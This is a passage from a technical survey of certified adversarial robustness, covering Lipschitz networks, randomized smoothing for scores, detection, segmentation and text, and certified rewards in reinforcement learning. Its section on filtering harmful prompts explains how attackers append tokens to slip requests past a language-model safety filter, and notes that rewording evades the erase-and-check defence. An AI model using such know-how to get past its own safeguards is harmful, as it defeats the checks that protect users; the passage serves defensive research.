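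A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness if the scores can change quickly. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. A standard network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with $L=1$ has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of 0.24.

The simplest bound on $L$ is the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This bound can be very loose. If one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, although the two layers together leave the input unchanged and so have a constant of 1. Even a 10% overestimate per layer compounds to a factor of 21 over 32 layers.

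Orthogonal matrices solve this problem for the matrix layers because they preserve the length of every vector. There are three main ways to train a network with such matrices:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but usually leaves it slightly off.
- A formula converts freely trained numbers into a matrix that meets the constraint. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$.
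- The training algorithm itself moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The certificate may still understate the true radius. With two classes and a single score whose sign gives the prediction, the certificate equals the distance to the decision boundary only if the score falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, so that their score approximates the distance to the boundary. This distance is a function with $L=1$, so the constraint does not rule out any two-class boundary, although training a large network to find a good one is harder.

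Smoothing works with any architecture, but Lipschitz networks cannot use standard attention, the core operation of transformers, because its sensitivity to input changes has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt and the effect of scale

Until recently, Lipschitz networks were small and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters. It uses the third method of keeping matrices orthogonal, in which each update multiplies the matrix by the exponential of a small matrix, approximated by the first few terms of its series. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

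Image networks must also combine information from neighbouring positions, usually by convolution, which takes weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

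With the same training data, adding parameters did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. A network with 512 million parameters then reached 55.8%, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

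Hu and colleagues studied the effect of model size on ImageNet, using a random 400 of the 1,000 classes and a radius of 1. At a fixed depth of 32 layers, quadrupling the width increased the number of parameters about 16 times and raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and not at all beyond 64 layers. The 30.0% is not comparable with results on full ImageNet, where the same one-billion-parameter design reached 21.1% certified accuracy.

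### Results side by side

The table groups results by dataset, norm and radius, and only figures within a group are comparable. "Runs" is the number of times the network must run to certify one image. BRONet and LiResNet are earlier Lipschitz networks. Results from before 2025 are marked as historical.

| Dataset, norm, radius | Method | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
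| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | not reported | 1 |
| | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, adversarial noise (2025) | 79% | 64% | not reported | 10,100 |
| | LiResNet (2023, historical) | 18.8% | 14.2% | not reported | 1 |
| | Smoothing with noise augmentation (2019, historical) | 57% | 37% | not reported | 100,100 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | 1 |
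| | BRONet, generated images (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated images (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | not reported | 1 |
| | BRONet, generated images (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | not reported | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, adversarial noise (2025) | 75.2% | 62.8% | not reported | 10,100 |
| | Smoothing with noise augmentation (2019, historical) | 66% | 43% | not reported | 100,100 |
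| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's survey (2024, historical) | 93.6% | none | 75.28% | no certificate |
| | Smoothing with noise augmentation, σ = 1 (2019, historical) | 47% | at most 14% | at most 47% | 100,100 |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 64% with smoothing, more than 40 points above LipNeXt. This lead is much larger than the standard error of their result, which is nearly 5 points. Part of the lead is due to their large pretrained classifier and denoiser. Pretraining cannot explain all of it, because the classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019 without pretraining still certified 37%.

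Researchers usually report smoothing and deterministic certificates at different radii, but some results are still comparable because a certificate at one radius also covers every smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Their smoothed classifier therefore certifies at least 49% at 36/255 (about 0.14), where the deterministic LipNeXt certifies 41.2% with a clean accuracy of 57.0%.

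The same reasoning gives a more even result on CIFAR-10. The smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies 62.8% at a radius of 0.5, and therefore at least 62.8% at 108/255 (0.42), where LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. At 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 81.7%, about level with the classifier that Salman and colleagues trained on extra data, which certified 81% at 0.25. LipNeXt has a higher clean accuracy, 92.7% compared with at most 84.3% for the smoothed classifiers that Hedayatnia and colleagues list.

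The methods differ much more in computation than in accuracy. LipNeXt could certify all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set with half as many runs as CERTIFY normally uses for one image. Each run of a two-billion-parameter network takes substantial computation, but smoothing with a diffusion model also has to run a 552-million-parameter denoiser on every noisy copy. This difference may determine the choice of method for a system that must return a certificate with each answer.

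Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing can issue false certificates. Making them much rarer reduces the certified radius only slightly, but the objection still applies where a single false certificate is unacceptable.

Deterministic certificates can also be false if the program that computes them has an error. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found flaws in the published code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the code had left uncertified.

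The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Underestimating the constant by 5% in each of 32 layers would inflate the radius about fivefold. LipNeXt avoids this estimate, but it trains with low-precision numbers, so its constant depends on rounding throughout training.

The table gives no attack results for its certified models, so it does not show the certification gap for any of them. The gap can be small when the training suits the certificate, as in the network that Chiu and colleagues tested, which had a gap of nine points.

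### The best results under attack

Adversarial training has kept improving with more data and computation. A CIFAR-10 model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues cite this result as the state of the art, although the best model in Bunzel's survey does slightly better.

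Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts robust accuracy from the resources used in training. The predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their own model used. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, but it suggests that realistic increases in scale alone won't close the remaining gap to clean accuracy.

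Certified accuracy also rises with more training data. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points for Lipschitz networks. If that rate continued, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much data. Brau and colleagues doubt that data can be scaled indefinitely.

De Palma and colleagues describe a wide gap between the best empirical and certified results for ℓ∞ perturbations, and say it has severely limited the use of certified training. Smoothing does not avoid this gap, because its certified ℓ∞ radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of coordinates.

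### What certified training costs, and where it helps

In LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter model's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 41.0% when it was trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255. With $L=1$, certifying the smaller radius requires a margin of 0.20, and certifying the larger one requires 1.41. The scores can change only at a limited rate, so a wide margin around one image leaves less room for a nearby image of another class. BRONet's loss therefore puts less weight on images whose margins are already large enough.

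Lower clean accuracy also limits empirical robust accuracy, which cannot exceed 41.0% for the model trained for a radius of 1. De Palma finds that certified training for ℓ∞ generally gives lower clean accuracy and lower empirical robustness than adversarial training.

However, certified training can fix catastrophic overfitting, a failure of single-step adversarial training. To save time, single-step methods generate each adversarial example with one large gradient step instead of several small ones. This works if the loss is nearly linear across the allowed region. But training can make the loss so nonlinear that a single step misses the worst points. The network's accuracy against single-step attacks then stays high while its accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero.

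De Palma and colleagues suspected that interval bounds would prevent it, because networks with tight bounds tend to have a more linear loss. They first measured the IBP loss of CIFAR-10 networks trained adversarially without IBP, and found that it was lower when training used more attack steps. They then trained networks with Exp-IBP, a loss that multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses, and tuned it for empirical robustness instead of certified accuracy.

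Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in the settings commonly used to study it. In some of them, it matched or beat adversarial training with five-step PGD while using only single-step attacks. With shallower networks and longer training, IBP alone beat ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at large radii. De Palma and colleagues also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that mimics IBP's effect and requires one extra run of the network. ForwAbs can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, and it takes much less time than Exp-IBP.

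These gains are over standard PGD training under particular conditions, not over the strongest models on the leaderboards. They still show that a tight bound need not reduce resistance to attacks. The outcome depends on the network's depth, the length of training, the radius and the bound's weight in the loss.

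## Certificates for scores, structured outputs and text

The proof of the certified radius requires a function that we can run on noisy inputs, noise whose distribution overlaps by a known amount with a shifted copy of itself, and a property of the output whose probability or average we can bound. The output need not be a class. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes three versions of smoothing, which predict a single class, a set of labels, or a number. For outputs other than classes, we also have to decide how much the output may change and still count as stable.

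### Average scores

For a score between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz form of the theorem limits the change in $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$, where $\hat h$ is the average score, to at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$. An average of 0.8 therefore stays between 0.63 and 0.91 after an input change of length $\sigma/2$. The score could measure medical risk or come from a reward model, a network that scores another system's outputs.

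Averaging scores keeps information about the network's confidence that a vote discards. In a vote, a noisy copy that the network classifies with 51% confidence counts as much as one it classifies with 99%. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that certified radius and confidence were only weakly related in the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. At $\sigma=0.25$, some images had a certified radius above 0.9 but a confidence score below 0.1.

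The bound uses only the average score, so it can be very loose. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise reaches the whole input space, so the average is 0.55 everywhere. Yet the bound allows the average to fall below one half after an input change of $0.13\sigma$, because the worst case is a function that equals 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere.

Kumar and colleagues tighten the bound by also using the distribution of the scores. They choose thresholds $s_1<\dots<s_n$ and measure the share $q_j$ of noisy copies that score at least $s_j$. Whether a copy reaches a threshold is a yes-or-no question, so the bound for two classes applies to each share. With $s_0=0$, adding up the steps gives

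$$\hat h(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_j)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose half of the copies score 0.7 and half score 0.9, so the average is again 0.8. After a change of $0.5\sigma$, the new bound is 0.76 instead of 0.63. With 100,000 samples, each measured share could be wrong by about 0.6 percentage points, which lowers the bound to just under 0.75. The method needs no extra runs of the network, and it significantly raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, whether a certified confidence of 0.75 means that the network is right 75% of the time depends on how well its scores match its actual accuracy.

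### Numbers without limits

If an output runs from $l$ to $u$ instead of from 0 to 1, the bounds widen in proportion to $u-l$. Suppose a network predicts the position of an object's edge in an image 1,000 pixels wide, and the average prediction is 500. If the input changes by $0.5\sigma$, the average could be anywhere from 309 to 691, even if all the noisy predictions were within a few pixels of each other. For an average of 900, the range is 783 to 963. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that the certificate is therefore weakest for objects in the middle of the image.

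Without limits on the output, knowing the average gives no certificate. Suppose the network returns a million on one noisy copy in a million, which adds 1 to the average. Moving the input $0.5\sigma$ towards the region where this happens can make such copies about 11 times as common, so they add 11. If the network instead returns a billion on one copy in a billion, the contribution can rise from 1 to 19. The possible increase grows without limit as these outputs become rarer and larger, and a sample of 100,000 copies will usually contain none of them.

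Chiang and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying the median. For any threshold $t$, the share of noisy copies with an output below $t$ is the average of a function that is either 0 or 1, so the usual bound applies. It follows that for every change of length up to $\varepsilon$, the median at $x+\delta$ lies between two percentiles of the outputs at $x$:

$$\underline{p}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \overline{p}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

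For $\varepsilon=0.5\sigma$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the noisy predictions of the edge are normally distributed with mean 500 and standard deviation 4 pixels, the median stays between 498 and 502. In practice, we sort the sampled outputs and choose positions slightly further out than the two percentiles to allow for sampling error.

A trimmed average is a compromise between the mean and the median. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized $\alpha$-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) discard the most extreme outputs before averaging. Here $\alpha$ is the share discarded at each end, not a failure probability. Suppose each noisy output falls within an acceptable range with probability 0.9. After the input changes by $0.5\sigma$, this probability is still at least 0.78. If we draw 100 outputs and discard the 30 highest and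 the 30 lowest, the average must be acceptable if at most 30 outputs fall outside the range. With a probability of 0.78 per output, this happens about 98% of the time. Without trimming, a single extreme output could move the average out of the range.

Median smoothing had already certified regression models with unbounded outputs, although Rekavandi and colleagues say that nobody had previously used smoothing to do this. Their certificate covers the average of a finite sample, small or large. They also propose a benchmark for systems that work out a camera's position from a photograph. The companion paper, *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024), defines robustness as the probability that the output stays acceptable and derives a certificate for plain averages of bounded outputs.

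Two papers build on this work. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into groups and computes a trimmed average within each. This suits models with several plausible answers. For example, if a car might turn left or right, averaging all the predictions could give a path straight ahead that the model never predicted. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, add the variance and the gradient of the smoothed output to the certificate. On a task with rotated handwritten digits, using the gradient gave significantly tighter certificates than $\alpha$-smoothing.

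*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) still applies plain averages to models that predict future movements. A designer can certify such an average by first clipping the model's outputs to a fixed range, although a wide range gives a weak certificate.

### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label. Chiang and colleagues treat the label and the four edges of each box as separate numbers and apply median smoothing to each. They certify a label only if its upper and lower bounds are equal. For the box, they try all 16 combinations of extreme edge positions and find the one that overlaps least with the true box. They measure overlap by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the smallest overlap is above 0.5, they count the detection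 as certifiably correct.

The list of boxes has no fixed length or order, which complicates the median. If noise produces an extra box at the top of the list, every other box moves down one place, and the median mixes edges from different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by label and image location, and sort each group by location. They also put a denoiser in front of the detector, because they do not retrain the detector on noisy images.

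They tested the YOLOv3 object detector on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with $\sigma=0.25$ and 2,000 noisy copies of each. They measured average precision, which is high if a detector finds most of the objects and reports few false ones. Smoothing lowered it from 48.66% to 31.93%. The certified average precision for ℓ2 changes shorter than 0.36 was 4.21%, and below 1% without the denoiser.

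A change of 0.36 is 1.44 times $\sigma$, so the certificate allows each edge to move anywhere between the 7th and 93rd percentiles of its noisy positions. It also allows all four edges of every box to reach their worst positions at once, whereas a real attacker needs a single change to the image that moves them all there.

Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector and lowered its recall, the share of objects it finds, by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate is probably quite loose. However, their attack estimated the gradient from five noisy copies per step. Salman and colleagues found that attacks on smoothed classifiers kept improving up to 128 copies, so a better attack might lower recall much further. The certified and attacked results also use different measures, so we can't subtract one from the other to get the certification gap.

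### Center smoothing

Unlike boxes, images and sets often cannot be reduced to a few numbers. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies any type of output for which we can measure the distance between two results. Its smoothed model runs the base model on noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball under this distance that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the ball's centre.

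The certificate uses a ball of radius $R$ around the centre, with $R$ large enough that the ball contains more than half of the outputs for every allowed input. At the altered input $x+\delta$, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs therefore has a radius of at most $R$. The first ball contains more than half of the outputs at $x+\delta$ and the second contains half, so they must overlap. Each centre is within $R$ of any point in the overlap, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart.

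The usual Gaussian bound gives the required size of $R$. Kumar and Goldstein allow a margin for sampling error by requiring 55% of the outputs to remain in the ball after the input changes. The ball must therefore contain 87% of the outputs at the original input for changes of length $\sigma$, and 98.3% for changes of length $2\sigma$.

Finding the exact centre can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the guaranteed limit from $2R$ to $3R$.

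They applied the method to a face detector, using one minus the intersection over union as the distance. For the median test image, the predicted box was certified to overlap the unaltered image's box by at least 80% under any ℓ2 change up to 0.5. This certificate requires a very consistent detector because, with $\sigma$ half as large as the allowed change and 10,000 noisy copies, the sampling margin forces $R$ to cover all but about five of the outputs.

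The face detection result doesn't measure whether the original box was in the right place. Chiang and colleagues compare the worst possible box with the true one, which is much more demanding, and their scenes contain several kinds of object. The two results therefore can't be used to judge which method is better.

Center smoothing requires the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two outputs is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Some useful distances satisfy this only approximately. Kumar and Goldstein also certified an image generator using one such distance, which measures how different two images look to people. It can break the inequality by a factor of two, so the limit grew from $3R$ to $10R$, and they certified only changes up to 0.05 in the generator's 128 input numbers.

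### Segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, car or pedestrian. If CERTIFY treated the whole labelled image as a single class, almost every noisy copy would count as a different class. A street scene of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has about 2.1 million labels. Even if each label had an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing in a noisy copy, only 12% of the copies would keep every label unchanged.

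Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, instead certify pixels separately and abstain on the unstable ones. They fix a threshold $\tau$ and keep a pixel's label only if its vote share is above $\tau$. Every label they keep then has the same certified radius,

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

For $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, the certified radius is 0.17. A few unstable pixels along the edge of an object no longer prevent a certificate for the rest of the image.

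Testing each pixel separately can also produce many false certificates. If each test had a failure probability of 0.001, an image with 2.1 million pixels could contain about 2,100 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of tests. With 100 noisy copies and $\tau=0.75$, a pixel needs 89 votes for its label if tested alone and 98 with this correction.

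Fischer and colleagues use the less strict Holm correction. It first applies the Bonferroni limit to the pixel with the strongest evidence. Each time a pixel passes, the limit for the next one depends only on how many pixels are left. Once 90% have passed, the limit is ten times as loose, and 97 votes are enough. The probability of any false certificate in the image is still at most 0.001.

On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, an unprotected network labelled 97% of pixels correctly. The smoothed network certified the correct label for 88% of pixels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. Performance dropped more on rare classes, and mean intersection over union, which weights every class equally, fell from 0.81 to 0.59. Certification took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for an ordinary run.

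Shrinking the images before running the network improved certified accuracy at higher noise levels. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.34, it rose from 34% at full size to 86% at half the width and height. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise, much as in the construction by Cohen and colleagues.

The table compares the main results for detection and segmentation. The sizes are ℓ2 lengths, and the measures differ between rows.

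| Task | Unprotected model | Certified result | Size of change | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in everyday scenes | 48.66% average precision | 4.21% average precision | 0.36 | recall lower by 1.1% |
| Box around a face | not applicable | at least 80% overlap with the original box, for the median image | 0.5 | not reported |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 97% of pixels | 88% of pixels | 0.17 | not reported |
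| Varied scenes (Pascal Context) | 77% of pixels | 55% of pixels | 0.17 | not reported |

A radius of 0.17 would let an attacker change one coordinate by 43 brightness levels in an image with more than six million coordinates. The certified share of pixels may also understate robustness, because it counts every unstable pixel as lost. An attacker may be able to flip any one of these pixels, but would have to flip them all with the same change to the image.

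*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the method by giving unstable pixels a broader class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", which reduces abstentions. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the guarantee to maps that show which pixels influenced a classification.

### Small changes to a text

A word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so a common measure of change in text is edit distance, the minimum number of tokens (words or parts of words) to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Texts separated by a small edit distance can still differ in meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence. A certificate may therefore guarantee the same answer for two texts that should get different ones.

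The noise that hides random words, described earlier, covers replacements only. An insertion or deletion shifts all the later words, so the hidden positions no longer match. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues solved this in 2023 with RS-Del, which deletes random tokens and closes the gaps. Suppose it deletes each token with probability 0.9 and the attacker inserts $k$ tokens. With probability $0.9^k$, the noisy copy loses all of the inserted tokens and looks exactly like a noisy copy of the original text. The top class therefore keeps at least $0.9^k p_A$ of the vote. If the attacker deletes $k$ tokens instead, the same argument in reverse gives a lower limit of

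$$\frac{p_A-(1-0.9^k)}{0.9^k}.$$

With two classes and $p_A=0.8$, the prediction is safe against three replacements, four insertions or eight deletions.

The direction of the edit matters because a deployed system receives only the altered text. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that if the attacker may insert tokens, a certificate computed on the received text must cover deletions, since deleting the inserted tokens restores the original. In the example, if the received text has a vote share of 0.8, its prediction matches the original's as long as the attacker inserted no more than eight tokens.

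Deleting 90% of the tokens may leave enough to recognise the topic of a long document, but not to follow an argument or notice a negation. Smoothing a language model's numerical inputs, as Li did for network intrusion detection, avoids this problem but gives no protection against changes in wording.

### Filtering harmful prompts

Some certificates for text don't use random noise. In 2023, Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues introduced erase-and-check, which protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker may add tokens to a harmful request to get it past the filter. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the prompt in many different ways, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

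If the attacker adds at most 20 tokens at the end, erase-and-check only needs to check the full prompt and the 20 versions made by removing between one and 20 tokens from the end. One of these 21 texts must be the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check rejects the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added. The certified detection rate for harmful prompts is therefore at least as high as the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered ones. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that ordinary rate was above 90%.

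If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, the number of checks grows quickly. For a 100-token prompt, covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 1,811 checks, while covering three tokens inserted at arbitrary places takes 166,751.

More checks also mean more false alarms, because a single flagged version is enough to reject a safe prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently with a probability of 0.5%, 21 checks would reject 10% of safe prompts, and 1,811 would reject nearly all of them. The real increase should be smaller, because the versions share most of their text and the filter will tend to classify them the same way.

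The guarantee covers only added tokens. An attacker can still get past the filter by rewording the request, or with the original request if the filter misses it.

### Keeping a model on topic

Domain certification, which Cornelius Emde and colleagues proposed in 2025, is for language models with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about tax. It bounds the probability of any particular off-topic response for every possible prompt, with no limit on how the attacker may change the prompt.

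The method adds a guide, a second language model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The guide never sees the prompt. For a response $y$ of $N$ tokens, let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives it after prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ the probability that the guide gives it. The system draws a response from the main model and returns it only if

$$L(y\mid x)\le c^N G(y),$$

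where $c$ is a constant chosen in advance. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then refuses to answer.

On any one attempt, the probability of returning $y$ is either zero or $L(y\mid x)$, and in the second case it is at most $c^N G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the total is at most

$$T\,c^N\,G(y).$$

The prompt does not appear in this expression, so no wording of the prompt can raise the probability above it. Suppose $c=16$ and the guide gives a 50-token off-topic response an average probability of one in a thousand per token. With a single attempt, the system returns this exact response with probability at most about $10^{-90}$.

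However, an attacker may accept any of a vast number of off-topic responses. To bound their combined probability, we must add the individual bounds. In this example, $c^N$ is about $10^{60}$, so the sum is useful only if the guide assigns all off-topic responses of this length a combined probability well below $10^{-60}$. A smaller $c$ would strengthen the guarantee, but the system would also reject more on-topic answers to which the guide assigns low probability.

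## Certifying the total reward a policy earns

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from observations, such as the picture on a game screen. In reinforcement learning, each action affects an environment and earns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to earn more. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. In a one-round version of the game Pong, an episode takes about 100 steps. The return is 1 if the policy scores the goal and 0 if its opponent does.

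An attacker who slightly alters the screen at each step of a game can make a policy play badly. Proving that no action ever changes would rule this out, but is stricter than necessary. In Pong, for example, a changed action may not reduce the total reward if the ball is moving away from the paddle. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the total reward directly and allows individual actions to change.

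### An attacker who watches the game

At each step $t$, the attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ to the observation. The changes share one budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B.$$

The attacker can spread this budget evenly or save it for the moment when the ball reaches the paddle. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 100 frames allows an ℓ2 change of 0.02 per frame, enough to change one pixel by five brightness levels. In the experiments, the attacker can alter each frame only once, when it first appears, but the altered frame may stay in the policy's memory for several steps.

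The defence, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. The policy acts on a single noisy copy, without the vote over many copies that a smoothed classifier takes, so each step still needs only one run of the network.

The radius theorem would apply to all the observations in an episode, treated as one long input, if the attacker had to choose every $\delta_t$ in advance and the observations did not depend on the policy's actions. The attack would then shift one long Gaussian by a fixed amount.

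But the attacker also sees the policy's actions, which reveal something about the noise. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the policy moves up if the first noisy observation is above zero and down otherwise. The attacker can then push the second observation in the same direction as the move. The half-space argument requires the pair of observations to follow a Gaussian shifted by a fixed amount, but here the centre of the second observation depends on the noise in the first.

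### Why watching does not weaken the bound

Kumar and colleagues prove a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for attackers who adapt. It applies to any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as whether the return reaches a threshold. The proof compares how likely a complete record of the episode is with and without the attack. The environment and the policy respond in the same way to the same history, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. If $w_t$ is the total offset added to the observation at step $t$, including both noise and attack, the ratio is

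$$\exp\left(\sum_t \frac{\delta_t\cdot w_t}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The rest of the proof simplifies the attacker without making the worst case any better for the policy:

1. Replace an attacker who makes random choices with one who doesn't. At least one sequence of those choices does as much damage as the random attacker does on average.
2. Spend any unused budget at the last step. This can only lower the worst-case probability.
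3. Work backwards from the last step. Once the history is fixed, the remaining budget is a known number and the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian. The worst-case probability depends only on the length of the remaining change, so a single push of that length along the first coordinate of the current observation can replace it.
4. Repeat until only one push of length $B$ is left, at the first step.

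This last attack is fixed before the episode begins, so the usual half-space calculation applies. If the smoothed policy reaches a reward threshold with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $p=0.95$ and a budget equal to $\sigma$, the bound is $\Phi(1.645-1)$, or 0.74. Doubling the budget lowers it to 0.36. Watching a real game helps an attacker decide when to attack, but this does not weaken the bound, because the bound already covers a game in which a single perturbation at the start does as much damage as the whole budget can do.

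Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing a one-step game in which the policy earns the reward only if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. A perturbation of length $B$ lowers the probability of success to exactly the value given by the bound.

This certificate applies to a policy in a particular environment, averaged over starting states and chance events, whereas a classifier's certificate applies to one input. To estimate $p$, Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 unattacked episodes, which takes more than an hour for one-round Pong on a single graphics card. If the deployment environment differs from the one they sampled, the estimate may be wrong.

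### From thresholds to expected return

Many games have more than two possible returns, so we can apply the bound at several thresholds and add up the results, as with the confidence scores described earlier. Suppose a policy earns between 0 and 200 points and, when nobody attacks it, reaches each threshold with the probability in the second column.

| Return of at least | No attack | Budget σ | Budget 2σ |
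|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Lower bound on expected return | 162 | 112 | 57 |

Each threshold adds 50 points times the probability that the return reaches it. More thresholds would raise the bound, because the sum counts a return of 149 as only 100.

The probabilities again come from a finite sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a single margin of error that is valid at every threshold at once. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. In the Cartpole task, a cart earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright. For this task, Kumar and colleagues instead computed a Clopper–Pearson bound for each of the 200 possible steps. They divided the allowed failure probability by 200 and still got slightly better certificates than with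 the single margin.

### Certifying actions and searching the alternatives

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a separate budget $\varepsilon$ at every step instead of one for the whole episode. Over $H$ steps, the total length of the changes can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt H$, which is 1.41 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $H=200$.

They start by certifying single actions. Their policies use a Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each action. They average these estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and take the action with the highest average. The two highest averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, replace $p_A$ and $p_B$ in the radius formula. For averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and $\sigma=0.5$, the action cannot change within a radius of 0.15. Often two actions lead to nearly the same future reward, and the radius is then small or zero. At their settings,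 the averages must differ by at least 2.4% of the full range to give any certificate, because of sampling error. The policy still takes its preferred action without a certificate, because it cannot abstain mid-game.

In Pong, the certified radius grows as the ball approaches the policy's paddle and drops sharply once the opponent has missed. The actions that attacks can change most easily are therefore the ones that matter least, which is a good reason to certify the total reward instead of counting certified actions.

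Wu and colleagues extend certification from actions to returns with a tree search called CROP-LoRE. At each state, the search computes which actions an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ might be able to cause. It tries all of them, follows every resulting path to the end and records the lowest return. It then raises $\varepsilon$ to the next value at which another action becomes possible, and continues.

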